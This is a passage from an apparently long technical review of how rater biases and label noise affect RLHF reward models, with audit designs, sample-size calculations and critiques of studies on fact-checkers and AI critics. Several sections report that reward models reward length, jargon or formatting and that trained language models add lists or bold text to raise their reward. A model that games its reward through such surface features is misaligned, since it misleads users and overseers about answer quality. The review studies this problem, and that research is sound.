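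The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern. Random swaps move every preference towards 50%, but the better answer still wins most often as long as fewer than half the labels are swapped. For example, a pair with a true gap of 1 normally splits 73 to 27. Swapping 24% of the labels changes the split to 62 to 38, which halves the gap to 0.5 but keeps the answers in the right order.

Reward models trained on noisy labels can still make worse choices, because real training data is limited. With 10% of the labels swapped, DeBERTa's preferred answer changed in 11% of test pairs compared with the version trained on the original labels. Wu also had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used the reward models trained on swapped labels to pick the best, and scored those picks with the model trained on the original labels. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better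 than random. The scores that the models trained on swapped labels gave their own picks still rose as they chose from more answers, as they would with any scorer, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two.

The damage depended heavily on which labels Wu swapped. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins almost destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. In DeBERTa, the preferred answer changed in 40% of test pairs after the small-margin swaps and 23% after the large-margin swaps. This matters for shared biases because they reverse close comparisons first. In the earlier example, a bonus of 1 for confident tone can reverse a comparison only when the answers differ in quality by less than 1.

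A shared bias differs from random swaps, even swaps of close pairs, because it gives the reward model a pattern to learn. If raters consistently favour confident answers, the reward model learns to favour them too, and the margin doesn't have to shrink. Accuracy on a test set labelled by the same raters is then misleading. In the opening example, a reward model that wrongly prefers A agrees with 62% of the raters, while one that correctly prefers B agrees with only 38%. Using Wu's undamaged reward model as the standard has the same limitation, because that model learned from the original labels and would share any bias in them.

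Consistent errors also do harm with far fewer labels. Zhang and colleagues removed every example with a list from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. When two answers differed only in that one had a list, the model scored that one higher 51% of the time. After they added pairs in which the answer with the list always won, making up 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. The same amount of data favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

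Zhang's experiment was close to a worst case, because the added pairs differed only in formatting and no other examples showed the reward model that a response with a list could be rejected. In ordinary data, formatting varies along with everything else, so a weak bias among raters would be harder to learn from so few examples. Even so, consistent labels on less than 1% of the data gave Zhang's reward model a strong new preference, while Wu had to swap at least 16% of labels at random to halve the margin.

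### Biases that reward models add

A reward model may favor a feature because its raters did, but training can also exaggerate a slight tendency or create a preference the raters never had. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness.

They first examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train four open reward models. When only one answer had a list or similar structure, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. Answers with lists or technical terms may also have been better in other ways, so these figures don't show that raters were biased. But a reward model can't easily separate these features from the qualities that accompany them. If good answers tend to contain jargon,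 the model can lower its training error by rewarding jargon.

Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, and compared the two rewrites. This way both answers had GPT-4o's rewriting habits, but only one had the feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. For vagueness, the researchers judged the pairs themselves because the questions needed expert knowledge.

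The reward models' preferences often differed from people's. The models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, whereas people did so in 33.7%. They preferred the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. People and reward models preferred lists about equally often. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

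Averaged over the five features, the models' choices differed from the human majority in 39.4% of pairs, compared with about 50% for random choices. Even a perfect reward model would sometimes differ from the majority, because the majority itself is uncertain. Individual judges agreed with it only 72% to 86% of the time on average, depending on the feature, even after the researchers excluded ties.

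Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The simplest explanation is that reward models learned to use these features as shortcuts, so part of the bias arose in training. But the people in this experiment had not labelled the training data. They saw pairs that made the feature easy to spot, and they had to explain their choices in detail. Raters working quickly through ordinary pairs might have been more impressed by jargon. The comparison can't rule this out, because the original raters never judged the rewritten pairs.

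Other results show more directly that reward models can acquire a bias that doesn't come from raters. Half of the labels in Wu's training data were swapped at random, so the data contained no information about which answers people preferred. DeBERTa still gave higher scores to longer answers, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between length and score. When it was trained on the original labels, the ordinary correlation was 0.16. The preference for length after training on the swapped labels must have come from the model or the way it was trained.

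Zhang and colleagues found a possible second case. After they removed all examples with bold text, their reward model still preferred bold in 57.5% of pairs. With only 200 pairs, that is barely distinguishable from 50%. If the preference is real, it may come from the underlying language model, which already used bold often.

Training a language model with the reward model can strengthen any of these preferences. Zhang and colleagues found that this training increased the use of bold text and lists, and that the increase was larger when the language model kept producing new answers for the reward model to score than when it learned from a single fixed batch. Adding a list is easier than improving what an answer says, so a model that can try both will often learn to add lists first. So a developer who sees a language model using too many lists can't conclude that raters liked them that much.

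Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced some of the biases by adding counterfactual examples to the training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had a feature such as jargon, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the other answer. They used between 500 and 1,000 new pairs for each feature.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
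|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List formatting | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. For lists and flattery, the reward models had not favoured the feature more often than people did, and the new examples made them favour it too rarely.

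These examples teach a reward model that a feature doesn't make a bad answer good. The feature never appears in an answer that deserves to win, so the reward model may learn to penalise it. Developers also have to name the feature in advance and decide how much it should count, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the majority human judgment as their standard. That works for biases that training added, but if the judges had all missed the same wrong date, closer agreement with them would have made the reward model worse.

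## Finding perceptual bias in a labelling pipeline

An auditor can look for perceptual bias by planting known errors in answers and comparing how often raters find the same error when one other feature of the answer changes. The audit below is a proposal based on experiments described earlier, so its interpretations of the possible results are inferences, not findings.

### Building the test answers

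Experts first check every factual claim in a set of answers. The auditor then makes four versions of each answer, varying whether the tone is neutral or confident and whether the answer contains one planted error. In the Suez example, the confident version might open by saying there is no doubt about the canal's history, while the sentence with the date stays the same word for word. Adding confident or hesitant words to that sentence would change the claim itself. "The canal probably opened in 1859" is a weaker claim than "the canal opened in 1859", so a rater could reasonably object to it less.

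In the experiment with hidden preambles, the models wrote a new answer in each style, so the errors changed along with the tone. Planting the same error in both versions keeps the error constant while the tone changes. Experts can also check the claims from a plain list of statements, which removes the tone. Hosking and colleagues had separate raters confirm that the styles came across as intended, a precaution worth copying.

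The supposedly error-free answers need equally careful checking. Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in about a fifth of ordinary answers. An auditor who assumed such answers were sound would count some of the raters' correct flags as false alarms.

Each rater should see only one version of an answer, chosen at random, and the test answers should be shuffled in with ordinary work. If half the answers contained a mistake, raters would soon notice and start looking for mistakes. The errors should also vary in kind and position, because a confident tone might hide a wrong date but not a contradiction, and raters tend to skip the ends of answers.

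Asking raters about errors changes how they work, so an auditor can have one group give its usual ratings and a separate group say whether each answer contains an error. Suppose a confident tone raises the first group's ratings of faulty answers more than its ratings of sound ones, but the second group finds errors equally often whether or not the tone is confident. This would suggest that raters can find the errors when asked to, but that in their usual work they either don't look for them or don't mind them.

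### How many judgements the audit needs

Suppose that raters catch 80% of the errors in neutral answers, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a fall to 70% in confident ones. By convention, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (its power), and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of faulty answers that raters must judge in each condition is about

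n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.70)² ≈ 290

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the standard bell curve for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The middle term reflects how much the two hit rates vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the hit rates, so small effects take many judgements to find. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,090 judgements per condition.

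These figures assume that the judgements are independent. But some raters are consistently more careful than others, so 20 judgements from one person carry less information than 20 from different people. Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per rater and ρ is the correlation between judgements from the same rater. If each rater judges 20 faulty answers and ρ = 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, and the auditor needs about 840 judgements per condition, or 42 raters. Fewer raters are needed if each one judges both tones, because a rater's general carefulness then affects both sides of the comparison.

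The same formula applies to raters who share a workplace. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much precision as 48 independent raters. They use 0.1 as an illustrative value because they know of no direct measurement of this correlation for RLHF raters.

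Using many raters doesn't make up for planting few errors. If 29 people each judge the same ten errors, they produce 290 judgements, but tone may matter unusually much or little for those ten.

A fall in hits also doesn't establish that raters have become worse at telling faulty answers from sound ones. If false alarms stay at 20%, a fall in hits from 80% to 70% reduces d′ from 1.68 to 1.37. With 290 faulty and 290 sound answers in each condition, the auditor has about a 50% chance of detecting that reduction. To have an 80% chance, the auditor needs about 610 of each in each condition.

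The follow-up experiments take even more work because they test whether a change in the task closes the gap between the two tones. To show that a change removes a 10-point gap, the auditor needs about 540 judgements of faulty answers in each of four groups (neutral and confident answers, each with and without the change). Adding the same number of error-free answers brings the total to 4,320 judgements, or about 68 hours of work at 57 seconds each. Showing that a change halves the gap takes about 2,250 judgements of faulty answers per group. It therefore makes sense to establish that tone has a large effect before investigating how it works.

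### Finding the stage at which raters lose the error

After finding a gap, the auditor can change one part of the task at a time and randomly assign raters to the ordinary or changed version. The table lists the main results to look for and the rival explanations that each result would not rule out.

| Change to the task | Result | What it supports | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
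| Pay for correct verdicts | Gap closes | Raters had skipped the error, or had noticed it and said nothing | Either of these, since pay can't separate them |
| Pay for correct verdicts | Gap remains | Raters were already giving honest verdicts | The bonus was too small to change how they worked |
| Highlight one sentence | Gap closes | Raters had not looked at the sentence | The highlight made them suspicious |
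| Highlight one sentence | Gap remains | Tone has its effect after raters look | Raters glanced at the sentence without reading it |
| Ask what the answer said | More wrong or missing replies after a confident answer | Raters skipped or misread the words | They forgot them, or replied from their own knowledge |
| Ask what the answer said | Equally accurate replies | Raters took in the words in both versions | They guessed that the question was coming |
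| Ask whether the claim is true | "True" more often after a confident answer | Tone changed what raters believed | Raters find it easier to agree with a confident writer |
| Ask whether the claim is true | "False" equally often | Raters could recognise the error, but thought it minor or didn't report it | The question raised a doubt they hadn't had before |
| Reveal the source only after reading | The source still matters | The source affects judgement or reporting | Raters reinterpreted the answer from memory |
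| Reveal the source only after reading | The source no longer matters | The source affects what raters look at or how they read it | Raters had made up their minds before they saw it |

For these comparisons to work, the auditor has to highlight sentences in error-free answers too, or raters will learn that a highlight means a mistake. Those answers also let the auditor test the main rival explanation, that highlights make raters more suspicious and don't just direct their attention. This is the case if raters start flagging highlighted sentences that are true.

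The auditor should ask what the answer said only after the text has disappeared, and should ask each rater only once, because raters who have seen the question before will read the next answer differently. A rater who replies "1869" after reading "1859" may have misread the date or may know when the canal opened. The auditor can estimate how many raters know the date, and so could have recognised the error, by asking people who never saw the answer.

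Removing a confident tone recreates the neutral version, which confirms that tone matters but doesn't show at which stage. A source label, such as "written by an engineer", is more useful because raters can see it before or after the text. The same logic applies in the experiment where participants learned from a coin what was at stake only after the drawings had disappeared.

Several results together are more informative than any one alone. Suppose the gap remains when raters earn a good bonus but closes, with no rise in false alarms, when the auditor highlights the sentence. Suppose also that raters of confident answers can report the date they saw less often. The best explanation is that a confident tone leads raters to skip the sentence, and that money alone doesn't make them read it. If raters report "1859" equally often in both versions but call it true more often in the confident one,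 the tone has changed whether they believe a date they did read.

A gap can also seem to close because raters have little room left to improve. Suppose that highlighting raises the hit rate from 80% to 96% in neutral answers and from 60% to 92% in confident ones. The gap shrinks by 80%, from 20 percentage points to 4. On the bell-curve scale used for d′, it shrinks by only about 40%, from 0.59 to 0.35.

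The auditor also cannot neatly divide the missed errors into those a rater did not read and those she read but believed. A rater who skipped a wrong date might have believed it even if she had read it. Highlighting the sentence would then leave her verdict unchanged, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that she had read it the first time.

### Recording what raters look at

Questions and highlights interfere with the task, whereas recording where raters look can, in principle, leave it undisturbed. However, precise recordings come from small or unusual samples. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used a laboratory eye tracker, but all their participants had at least a master's degree, and the researchers had chosen pairs of answers that contrasted strongly. Participants could also skip up to 15 of their 45 prompts if they felt unqualified to judge them, which paid raters may not be allowed to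 do.

Webcams are cheaper but less precise. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) recorded webcam gaze and mouse movements while Mechanical Turk workers questioned language models on topics of their own choice. Workers had to reach 70% accuracy when calibrating the eye tracker. The researchers removed 24 of the 83 participants for poor recordings or weak summaries of their conversations.

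In 695 comparisons between two answers, a program that used the recordings correctly predicted which answer the worker preferred 64% of the time. Its accuracy was 63% without the gaze data and 61% without the mouse data. Programs that used only the text were right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The 64% figure is probably too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the comparisons, including those they later tested the program on. When the program used every feature, it scored 61%.

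Mouse data was useful partly because workers had to scroll through long answers. For short answers, mouse and eye movements were only weakly correlated. Scrolling records are easy to collect, but they show only that a sentence was on the screen.

The recordings don't measure bias. Workers spent more time on answers they preferred and read further into them, as Chang and colleagues expected, but they may have kept reading because they liked an answer or come to like it because they had read more of it. The recordings also have no reference labels, so among workers who read everything, those who believed a false claim look the same as those who were right.

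An auditor could learn more from such recordings by planting errors in the answers. If raters reach the error less often when the tone is confident, tone affects sampling. If they reach it equally often but flag it less, tone affects a later step. The auditor should compare all raters assigned to each tone, not only those who reached the error. Perhaps only careful raters finish a confident answer, while nearly everybody finishes a neutral one. A comparison limited to those who reached the error would then compare careful raters with ordinary ones.

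This test needs to show which sentence, and preferably which word, a rater looked at. De Langis and colleagues consider webcams too imprecise to track the small eye movements of reading, so they had raters uncover blurred text with the mouse. They counted a word as read if the pointer stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. The method records attention but not understanding, and it slows people down. Seven of the 20 people who commented on it in a pilot study complained, mainly about the slower reading.

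Time is easier to record than gaze but harder to interpret. De Langis and colleagues found that pairs of raters who disagreed had read more slowly than pairs who agreed, at 338 milliseconds a word compared with 315. They had also switched between the two answers more often, though rereading was, on the whole, more common among raters who agreed. The researchers suggest flagging unusually fast work as possibly poor, but filtering out fast work would not have targeted the disagreements in their data.

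The most likely reason is that raters take longer on hard comparisons and also disagree more about them. The differences are small, and the same rater appears in several pairs, so the statistical tests are less reliable than they look. Slow reading also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and made more mistakes. Reading time is most useful when the auditor compares two versions of one answer that are equally difficult and differ only in tone.

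### What agreement and explanations leave out

Most projects check quality by measuring how often raters agree, but agreement can be high even when raters miss most errors. Suppose that 20% of answers contain an error, and each rater independently catches 18% of those errors and never flags a sound answer. Two raters will agree on 94% of the answers, because both will nearly always say that nothing is wrong.

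Statisticians adjust such figures for agreement by chance, but the result depends on the formula. Gwet's AC1, the measure that Hosking and colleagues used, gives 0.94 for these two raters. Cohen's kappa, another common measure, gives 0.15, so an auditor who used it would at least notice a problem. But if both raters catch the same obvious 18% of errors and miss the rest, they agree perfectly and both measures equal 1.

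In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, agreement on factual errors was 0.64, which they describe as good. In their second experiment, which used a similar set-up, raters missed most of the factual errors that the researchers found.

Raters' explanations are also weak evidence, since people will justify choices they never made. Asking raters to choose from standard reasons adds little. De Langis and colleagues had raters choose a reason for each preference, such as "more accurate" or "more concise", and the link between reasons and agreement fell just short of significance. An explanation is more useful when it includes a detail the auditor can check. A rater who writes that the answer wrongly gives the date as 1859 must have read the date and recognised the mistake.

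### What an inconsistent rating means

Showing raters the same item twice reveals whether they are consistent, but it misses raters who misread an answer the same way each time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), who analysed the unstable greeting ratings described earlier, recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. They estimate that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to judge one rater's consistency.

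Repeated items have to be identical, because a rater might have a good reason to score different answers differently. Ghafouri and colleagues began with 136 pairs of similar items from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that people had with language models and scored. The same person had scored the two items in each pair at least 15 points apart, but only 65 of the pairs involved identical answers.

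Showing raters the same item twice is more useful when the item contains a planted error. Suppose raters catch 60% of such errors. If 60% of raters know the relevant fact and always catch the error, and the others never do, every rater will give the same verdict both times. If every rater instead has an independent 60% chance of catching it each time, only 52% will give the same verdict twice. A rater who correctly identifies the error once and misses it the other time evidently knows enough to recognise it, so ignorance doesn't explain the miss.

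Without a planted error, it is hard to tell why a rater's scores are inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who scored two requests to disable a nuclear reactor's protections, both worded in technical terms. The rater gave one the maximum harm score of 100 and the other 0. The researchers class this as a preference formed on the spot from the surface wording. But a rater who misread the second request, and didn't understand that it was dangerous, would also score it 0. Asking the rater what each request would lead to could distinguish the two explanations.

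Raters can be inconsistent because of bias, difficulty or honest uncertainty, and an auditor can look for signs of each. If an item is difficult, many raters will be inconsistent on it. Raters who are honestly uncertain should choose "unsure" or report low confidence when they have the option. Bias should move scores in one direction whenever a particular feature, such as technical wording, changes. These signs can overlap, because people may rely on wording most when they are least sure.

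The harmfulness ratings described earlier came from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of majority labels and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points, but the details of their analysis support smaller effects.

The 13.2 points are the difference between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. Keeping only the more consistent half would move the overall mean by about half as much, or 6.6 points. The flipped labels come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent raters, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent ones changed it on 11. Those 28 changes would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If the figure was calculated this way,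 removing the less consistent raters changes the verdict on only 17 prompts, or about 11%.

Some of those flips could be due to chance, because a small change in the pool of raters can reverse the verdict on a prompt that divides them evenly. The simulation didn't compare these results with those from randomly chosen halves, which would have shown how many flips to expect by chance.

The measure of inconsistency is a larger problem. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, because the raters did not score the same prompt twice. They then divided this by the variation expected in a random selection of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the scores vary about as much within a theme as in a random selection, which they interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

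Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harmfulness. For example, a dataset might have three serious themes, each with five severe prompts and five moderate ones, and a fourth theme with ten harmless prompts. A strict rater gives 100 to the severe and moderate prompts and 0 to the harmless ones, while a lenient rater gives 100 only to the severe prompts. Each rater would give exactly the same scores as before if asked again.

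| Rater | Mean score | Ratio in serious themes |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 75 | 0 |
| Lenient | 37.5 | a little above 1 |

The lenient rater looks inconsistent only because she distinguishes between severe and moderate prompts. In the real data, raters with higher ratios gave lower harm scores (correlation −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistent raters err towards permissiveness, but raters with stable, lenient standards could produce the same pattern.

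The analysis of similarly worded prompts is better evidence of instability, though it covers only seven pairs. On the three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. PluriHarms contains no independent standard for how harmful a prompt is, so neither analysis shows that consistent raters are more accurate. A developer who removes inconsistent raters might remove careless readers or people who draw finer distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would improve a reward model.

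### Changes in the rater's state

The same rater may also judge differently after hours of distressing work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call this a rater state shift, where "state" means the rater's current emotions, attention and self-control. They suggest that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional approval over answers that move on to practical help.

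They calculate, again with illustrative inputs, how such a shift would affect a reward model. If 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the sympathetic answer, the overall preference for that answer rises by 3 points. A pair that would have split 50–50 splits 53–47, which corresponds to a gap of 0.12 in the reward model's scores.

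Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a test, but they say they have no direct evidence that preference raters changed in this way or that such a change affected any model's training data. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from people who moderate content or label it for safety.

Only one of their five predictions concerns raters directly: the longer raters are exposed to distressing content, the more they should prefer unconditional approval. Testing it requires records that companies keep private. The other four concern finished models' answers. One is that sympathetic language will increase most on prompts about trauma or loneliness and hardly at all on neutral ones. A company could produce that pattern deliberately, so finding it would not show that strained raters caused it.

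The planned pilot study would give 200 prompts to three successive versions of Tulu 3, an open language model, and measure the language of the answers. It is meant to check whether the measurements are reliable. It can't test the effect of human strain, because GPT-4o, an AI model, supplied the preference ratings for the new comparisons used to train Tulu 3.

The framework is more directly useful as a guide to which records an auditor should examine, including how long a rater has been working, how many recent prompts were distressing, and when the instructions changed. The hypothesis gains support if preferences drift during a session even after the auditor accounts for the topic, the model version and the instructions, and loses support if they stay stable.

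Such drift could mean that tired raters notice less or that they want something different. Planting errors evenly through the session could help to show which. If d′ falls during the session, raters are getting worse at telling faulty answers from sound ones, whether because they skip more or read less carefully. If d′ stays the same while their preference for sympathetic answers grows, the change is more likely in what they value or report. The prompts would have to be in random order, or a difficult batch at the end of the day would look like fatigue.

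## Correcting perceptual bias and the limits of correction

If raters miss errors in confident answers, a developer can change the rating task so that they miss fewer, or keep the labels and adjust the results. Changing the task can capture information that raters would otherwise not have recorded. The existing labels lack this information, so adjusting the results requires adding expert labels or an assumption about how the bias works.

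### Checking one claim at a time

Raters who skip sentences or settle on an overall impression early may do better if they have to judge each part of an answer separately. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) recommends splitting an answer into individual facts before checking it, so that fluent writing has less influence on whether raters believe the answer.

*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) compares accuracy ratings for whole medical answers with labels for each of their sections, and suggests that an overall rating can hide many errors. The correlation between an answer's accuracy rating and its share of sections with errors was only −0.39. Even among answers with an error in every section, the most common overall rating was "fully accurate". Most answers had an error in at least one section, so the section labels may be strict, and some raters may have noticed the errors but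 thought them minor.

Detailed checking can also produce false alarms. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), annotators marked the exact words that were wrong in short highlights of longer descriptions. Only 24% of the annotators passed an attention check that contained a very prominent error. Experts reviewed 20 marked passages for each of three error types and found no error in slightly over half of them. Annotating only 120 items cost almost £800, including pilot studies.

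False alarms add up when an answer contains many claims. If a rater wrongly flags 5% of true claims, and these errors are independent, about 40% of error-free answers with ten claims will receive at least one flag. A project that rejects every flagged answer would discard many good ones.

Asking raters a separate question about accuracy takes less effort than checking every claim. It should help when raters notice an error but let a good explanation outweigh it in their overall preference. It helps less when they never notice the error. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers separately about factual errors, and the crowdworkers still missed most of the errors in assertive answers.

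### Giving raters evidence instead of verdicts

Raters who read a false claim may believe it because they don't know the facts and don't look them up. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested ways to help such raters. Raters recruited on Prolific, who could search the web, judged whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searched for evidence, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Labels from high-quality human raters served as the reference.

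The fact-checker was correct on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, while individual raters working without it were correct 75.1% of the time. But raters did better than the fact-checker on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Jain and colleagues therefore compared different kinds of help on those sentences, using a separate group of about 72 raters for each kind.

| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
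|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 69.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | No significant gain | 86% | Significantly worse than without help |

Showing raters quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but misled raters when it was wrong, as pre-annotation can. Another group saw one argument for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate", which neither misled nor helped them.

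The benefit of quotations is less certain than the table suggests. Quotations were the only one of nine kinds of help to produce a significant overall gain (p = 0.023), and with that many comparisons, one such result could easily occur by chance. The size of the gain is also unclear, because the separate figures for right and wrong verdicts imply an unassisted average of about 67%, not 69.3%.

The researchers then combined AI and human ratings, using the AI's verdict when it was confident and a majority vote of human raters otherwise. Accuracy was 89.3% with unassisted raters and 91.3% with raters who saw quotations. However, the assisted ratings came later, from a pool that included people who had already done the task, so practice may explain part of the difference.

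By a third round, individual unassisted raters were right 82.7% of the time. Quotations no longer gave a significant benefit, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, but raters also slowed from about 25 sentences an hour in the first round to 13 in the third, though the third-round figure includes groups with AI help. Weaker raters may also have dropped out.

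At those speeds, checking a ten-sentence answer would take 24 to 46 minutes. Raters in the projects described earlier spent less than a minute on each item. Few developers could check all their training data this way, but they could check a sample.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how better rating conditions affect a reward model. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of preference pairs under different conditions. The reward model averaged 71.0 across benchmarks before training on these pairs.

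| What annotators had | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Guidance on what a good answer needed | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| A full checking procedure, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points in an earlier test, so the choice of pairs could explain the gain of 0.4. The gain of 3.2 is too large to explain that way. It supports giving raters tools, but the procedure combined several tools with rules such as a required web search for factual claims. It isn't clear from the experiment which of these helped, or whether raters noticed more errors or applied a clearer standard.

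### AI-written critiques

A critique tells raters where to look and what might be wrong, so it can help at both the sampling and reading stages. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to critique computer code. Contractors at OpenAI inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each one, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could tell whether a critique had found them. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT.

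CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code alone, even though the contractors typically had five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments covered more of the serious problems than those working alone. They also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself.

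This trade-off is hard to avoid, because a longer list of possible problems will usually include more real bugs and more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could make the critiques longer or shorter, but they did not know which balance would produce the best training data. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own. They may therefore have concentrated on the places it pointed to, which could make the bugs it missed harder to find.

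CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When people reviewed answers that CriticGPT had criticised, they agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit if the 6% covers all "flawless" answers. If CriticGPT criticised half of them, for example, the 24% would amount to 12% of all "flawless" answers. Some reviewers may also have accepted problems that CriticGPT invented.

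McAleese and colleagues did not test whether critiques led to better language models. They warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce others, and that consistent new biases could make training worse. A mistake in one critique can mislead everyone who reads it, whereas unaided raters tend to make some of their mistakes independently.

A project can measure this influence by having people rate each item before and after they see the AI's opinion. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, first on their own and then with an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had deliberately made some of the AI's scores wrong. The experts knew that the AI could make mistakes, but not that some were planted. Comparing the two sets of ratings shows whether a wrong score changes an expert's mind. The first set also provides a reference free of AI influence,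 but the design requires a second round of rating.

### Training, expertise and hidden authorship

Training can teach people where to look and what a fault looks like. The half-hour session for intelligence analysts improved their ability to tell AI-made images from photographs. How much training helps with text will depend on whether raters miss errors they could recognise or lack the knowledge to recognise them.

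Expert raters know more, but they still miss errors. McAleese and colleagues believe that the contractors missed bugs mainly because they made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they did not know particular Python libraries and because some bugs were hard to find. An expert who reads as selectively as other raters will still miss an error at the end of an answer. Since experts are expensive, it makes sense to use them mostly for reference labels.

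Hiding which model wrote an answer takes much less effort. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* also recommends shuffling the order of answers so that their position doesn't reveal the model. Knowing the author can affect ratings. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors typically rated their own bug descriptions higher than independent raters did. The contractors may have been proud of their descriptions, or understood them better because they had written them. Hiding the author doesn't hide the style, so a confident tone can still sway raters.

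### Adjusting a ranking for style

Public rankings such as Arena and length-controlled AlpacaEval can adjust for style after people or AI judges have made their choices. The usual method adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*m*_A − *m*_B + γ × (*s*_A − *s*_B))

Here *m*_A and *m*_B are the strengths of the two language models, and *s*_A and *s*_B measure a style feature of their answers, such as length. The coefficient γ is the effect of that feature on people's choices. A regression estimates all the strengths and γ together. The ranking then uses only the strengths, as if every model wrote in the same style.

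The earlier example of two language models shows how this can change a ranking. X's answers are worse than Y's by 0.2, but X sounds confident more often, and sounding confident adds one point to an answer's perceived quality.

| Which answer sounds confident | Share of comparisons | X wins |
|---|---|---|
| X's only | 48% | 69% |
| Both or neither | 44% | 45% |
| Y's only | 8% | 23% |
| All comparisons | 100% | 55% |

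X wins 55% of all comparisons and ranks first. But when the two answers have the same tone, X wins only 45% of the time. With enough comparisons, the regression estimates γ as 1 and X's strength as 0.2 below Y's, so Y ranks first.

Real rankings can change in the same way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up to first place after Zhang and colleagues retrained a reward model to ignore formatting.

Adjusting for a style feature, such as confidence or length, is correct only if the feature has nothing to do with quality. Suppose confident answers in the example really are better by one point, perhaps because the models sound confident when they have checked their facts. People would make the same choices, and the regression would again rank Y first. But X would be the better model, because it writes more confident answers.

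The planted-error audit described earlier can provide some of the missing information by measuring how much tone alone changes what raters notice. A developer can then adjust for that effect rather than for everything that tends to accompany a confident tone.

### Correcting an average with reference labels

A small set of expert labels can correct an average without anyone having to say what caused the bias. The formula is

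corrected mean = mean of all rater labels + mean of (reference − rater) on the checked subset

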